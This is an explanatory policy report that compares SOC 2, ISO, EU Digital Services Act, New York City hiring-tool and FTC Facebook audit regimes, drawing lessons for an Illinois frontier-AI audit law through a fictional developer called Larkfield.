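Critics of early AI audits say that there are no settled standards to audit against. The AI Disclosures Project's *One Year Later* (2025), which reprints an essay by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, points out that American accounting was in a similar position when disclosure became compulsory. After the stock market crash of 1929, an association of accountants proposed the idea of generally accepted principles. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 made companies that sold shares to the public report their finances truthfully and regularly, but left the details to accountants. The profession refined the rules over decades, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board took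 over only in 1973.

If Congress had waited for complete standards, investors would have gone without compulsory reports for another 40 years. The lack of AI standards is therefore a poor reason to delay reporting. But the accountants of the 1930s were standardising methods that businesses had used for centuries, an advantage that AI auditors lack. The AI Disclosures Project admits that it "didn't get very far" at first with a standard language for such a new technology.

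It found a more promising starting point in the logs and dashboards that technology companies already keep to run their services. Most developers have to know which version of a model is running, who can use it and when it changed. Standard-setters could begin with these records, much as the accountants began with ledgers, and leave measures of deception or biological risk until the science is better.

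Accountants in the 1930s also had a reason to agree. Congress had given the SEC the power to set accounting rules itself, and in 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if their methods lacked substantial authoritative support. Illinois has given no agency a similar power over AI audits. It would help to set a deadline, such as the end of 2027, for developers and auditors to agree on definitions, for example of what counts as a release. If they missed it, a state agency could impose one before the first required audits begin.

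## Comparison with security certificates, platform audits and hiring-tool audits

AI developers already pay for some outside audits. A bank that wants to send customer data to a model will usually ask the developer for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate first. These cover security or management rather than catastrophic risk. Three other kinds of audit are closer to what Illinois will require because public authorities imposed them. These are the yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union, bias audits of hiring software in New York City, and privacy assessments of Facebook.

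### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is a type of report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed for companies that handle other people's data. An independent accounting firm examines the company's controls against the institute's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company also describes the system being examined, which may be a single product.

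A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, had asked for a report on the check that blocks unreviewed launches. A Type I report dated 31 December 2026 would describe the check as it stood that day. A Type II report on the second half of the year should also mention the launch on 2 November, when a senior manager overrode the check.

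Type II reports are informative because the auditor lists her tests and every exception she found, even when her overall opinion is clean. But companies normally show these reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. For the public, they may publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, that leaves out the tests.

A company with a good audit report can still have a serious failure. The password manager LastPass had SOC 2 Type II reports when intruders stole copies of its customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022, partly by hacking an engineer's home computer. The theft doesn't show that the auditor was wrong, because the auditor's opinion covered only the company's stated controls.

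No law generally requires SOC 2 reports, but they spread because business customers refused to buy without them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to apply the same pressure by requiring frontier AI audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

### ISO certificates

An ISO certificate, whether for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) or AI management (ISO/IEC 42001), gives readers much less detail. The company decides which products, offices and teams the certificate covers. Auditors from a certification body read the company's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system, and repeat the full audit before renewing it.

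Security certificate auditors already track progress. If they find a serious failure to meet the standard, the company must fix it before it gets the certificate. For a minor failure, the company needs a plan that the auditors accept, and they check the repair on their next visit. Outsiders see none of this, because the public certificate contains little more than the company's name, the standard, the scope and the dates.

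Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM have also obtained certificates for parts of their AI business. Amazon's first certificate covered four cloud services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft's covered its 365 Copilot assistant, and IBM's covered its Granite models. The auditors assessed how each company manages the covered products, not whether the models were safe. A certificate for a commercial product does not have to cover the unreleased models that a developer's own staff use.

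### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent auditor to check, at least once a year, whether it meets its duties under the Act. These duties range from telling users why it removed their posts to assessing "systemic" risks, such as harm to children or elections.

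OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon face these audits. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties, including the audit, apply to ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

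The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists three possible conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". A positive conclusion gives reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

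The platform chooses its auditor but, as *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains, the auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, serve for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. Even so, three of the Big Four accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits.

The criteria are weaker than the independence rules. The Act uses words such as "timely" without defining them, and auditors have mostly accepted the platform's own definition. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook. EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. For example, Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. EY's contract ruled out opinions on what the law meant, so EY could confirm that Facebook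 met the 72-hour limit but not that 72 hours was fast enough. Publishing the definition still helps, because regulators and users can now object to it.

### What the platform audits found

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, the auditors found material errors in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms, according to Zornetta. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the second.

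| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The overall opinion gives readers very little information because 19 of 23 services received the same one. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but the improvement in them may be smaller than it looks. The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so an auditor can make the total look better by declining to judge a difficult duty. KPMG itself also audits some of these platforms.

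The results for individual platforms also need careful interpretation. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law. KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single negative conclusion could count several times as much as it would for another platform.

Critics mainly object to how little the auditors tested. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. One test can be enough for an automated step, since software should treat every case alike, but Holznagel points out that readers can't tell which interfaces or kinds of input the auditors tried. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which cause many of the risks that the Act addresses.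 If auditors of AI companies made the same exclusion, their audits wouldn't cover the models.

Platforms must send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Comparing this database with the platforms' own reports is an easy check, but Zornetta found that few auditors did it systematically. Larkfield's auditor found six missing releases by making a similar comparison.

### How X changed its auditor

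In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the European Commission was investigating the companies. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

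Their worry is understandable, but Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a duty for this reason. The auditor could give a conclusion based on the available evidence and warn readers that the investigation may uncover more. If the auditor declines to give one, an investigation that lasts for years leaves the duties that most need an outside audit without one.

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, gave conclusions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. It found basic gaps in how X assessed its risks. In one case, X claimed to have a separate risk assessment but didn't produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and unclear law, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO followed the accounting industry's guidance and gave no conclusion on those duties.

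KPMG's figures for the second round show no negative conclusions on any individual duty at X, although the overall opinion on X was still negative because of the investigations. Part of the fall in negative conclusions across all platforms therefore comes from X, which had replaced the auditor that had criticized it.

Changing auditors is legal and can make an audit more independent. FTI was also not always the stricter auditor. It found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had preliminarily found the opposite. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give that access.

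### The follow-up report

The DSA's rules on what follows an audit are its most useful part for AI companies. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a time for completing them. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that explains how it will follow each recommendation, or why it will not and any alternative it will take. It must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, though it may redact confidential material.

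These reports already provide a form of audited progress reporting. X (2025) replied to its auditor, BDO, duty by duty, repeating BDO's conclusion and recommendation above each reply. Larkfield could do the same for its preview route. The auditor would recommend blocking unreviewed previews by 30 June, and Larkfield would promise to do it by 31 May. The next year's auditor would then test every preview since 31 May. A reader with both years' reports could see the finding, the promise and the result.

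The next audit is essential because the reply is only a promise. KPMG found limited evidence of lasting repairs on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43 per cent of the second-round reports were negative on this duty. A platform can also keep refusing to make a change, though the public can at least see that the dispute is unresolved. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again declined to verify ages across its whole service.

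Not all of the third-round reports are out yet, but the criteria for protecting minors have already improved, because auditors no longer have to start from the company's own definition. The Commission published guidelines on the subject in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own measures with them. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks by following them or explaining why they don't, and auditors could challenge the results. But the guidelines aren't binding, and it was still unclear how far they would shape the third round.

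Other figures remain hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of the platform's AI-generated videos that was.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI hiring tools. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

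The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

These criteria are clear, but the rule on who needs an audit is not. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between a CV and references. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives 40 per cent of the weight to the score and 40 per cent to a recruiter's rating. An applicant has no way to tell these employers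 apart.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

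The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover their use, and others may have hidden the audit on an obscure page of their website. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The city can't calculate a compliance rate either unless it knows how many employers the law covers.

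The published results may also be unusually good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have good reason to do this, because the city's fines start at $500 and go up to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

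In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

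The agency relied mainly on complaints, but people who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Frontier developers have similar discretion, since the state AI laws let them decide which model updates are substantial enough to need a report. If Larkfield publishes four reports in a year, an outsider can't tell whether it made four substantial changes or twelve.

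### The Facebook assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the Big Four accounting firms, to do the assessments.

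PwC's assessment of the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness". During that period, Facebook learned that an outside researcher had used an app to collect data on its users and their friends and had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The public learned the scale from journalists and a whistleblower in 2018, not from an assessment. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order.

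PwC judged Facebook's controls against a privacy programme that Facebook itself had designed and described. Suppose a company's programme requires every app developer to accept its data rules. An assessor can confirm that all of them clicked "accept" without learning what any of them did with the data. The FTC alleged that Facebook enforced its rules inconsistently and was often more lenient with developers who were worth money to it. An assessor who only checked that enforcement procedures existed would have missed this uneven enforcement.

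The FTC could also have noticed more. It had to approve Facebook's choice of assessor, but after the first assessment Facebook had to give it the reports only if it asked. The copies that the public eventually got had redactions.

The 2019 order fixed several of these problems. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers assert. The FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive must certify compliance every quarter. The company must also notify both the FTC and the assessor of any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users, within 30 days of discovering it. Illinois could usefully copy this rule, since its AI law doesn't require developers to send incident reports to the auditor.

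### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Criteria | Evidence | Period covered | Who chooses and pays | Publication | Oversight of auditors | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Accountants' criteria; company picks the subjects and system | Records and tests of controls | Usually 3 to 12 months | Company | To customers, in confidence | Licensing boards and peer review | Data theft at LastPass despite its reports |
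| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Published standard; company sets the scope | Documents, interviews and samples | Three-year certificate with yearly visits | Company | Certificate only | Accreditation bodies | Readers can't see what the auditors found |
| DSA audit | EU law, often as the platform defines it | Documents, interviews and some tests | About a year | Platform | Audit and follow-up report, with redactions | No dedicated inspector | X replaced a critical auditor |
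| Local Law 144 | Fixed calculation with no pass mark | Hiring data or test data | Yearly audit | Employer | Results on the employer's website | None | 18 audits found at 391 employers, with no way to tell how many were due |
| Facebook assessments, 2012 order | Facebook's own privacy programme | Managers' statements and tests of controls | Two years | Facebook, with FTC approval | First to the FTC, later ones on request | FTC approved the assessor | Missed the Cambridge Analytica case |
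| Company accounts (US) | Common accounting rules | Records, tests and outside confirmations | Financial year | Independent directors choose; company pays | Accounts and auditor's opinion | PCAOB inspections | Enron; 23 per cent of inspected audits deficient in 2025 |
| Illinois AI audit | The statute and the developer's own framework | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | Not specified | Developer | Overview and redacted report | None | Not yet tested; first audits due from 2028 |

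The company pays the auditor in all seven cases, and usually chooses it too. The FTC's approval of PwC shows that a reputable firm vetted by a regulator will still miss violations if the company writes the criteria and supplies most of the evidence. In Illinois, no regulator vets the auditor, and developers will write most of their own criteria.

A rule for listed American companies would have made X's change of auditor more awkward. A company that replaces its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The old auditor must write a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could require the same of AI developers. This would cost almost nothing, and a developer that dismissed its auditor over six missing previews would have to explain the dismissal publicly.

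The comparison in the criteria column supports having someone other than the company write the rules, but a regulator doesn't need to have them all ready at the start. Under the DSA, platforms first disclosed their own definitions, and the Commission then issued guidelines on one of the most disputed subjects. Illinois could ask its first auditors to list how each developer defines terms such as "release" and "substantially modified". Officials could then compare the lists and replace the most lenient definitions before the second round of audits.

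Someone must also check the cases a company leaves out. New York's law would work much better if an employer that used hiring software but claimed an exemption had to file a short signed statement of its reasons. Frontier developers could similarly keep a list of every model update they judged too small to report. The auditor would then sample both that list and the published reports, but would still need server logs to find updates that appear in neither, as Larkfield's auditor did.

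Requiring more publication doesn't always make reporting more honest. New York employers had to publish their results, which gave them a reason to hide bad ones, whereas a SOC 2 auditor can list every exception in a report that only customers read. Secrecy also causes problems, as the Facebook assessments show, so at least regulators should get the full report. Illinois officials will not get it.

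*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites the DSA as evidence that regulators can require outside assessment in a sensitive industry with few experienced assessors. The second round of audits, which 23 services published, shows that this is feasible. But those audits became useful for tracking progress mainly through the follow-up reports, which the Illinois law does not require. The legislature could require developers to reply publicly to the auditor's recommendations within 30 days, with a date for each fix. It could also require the next auditor to report whether each fix worked.
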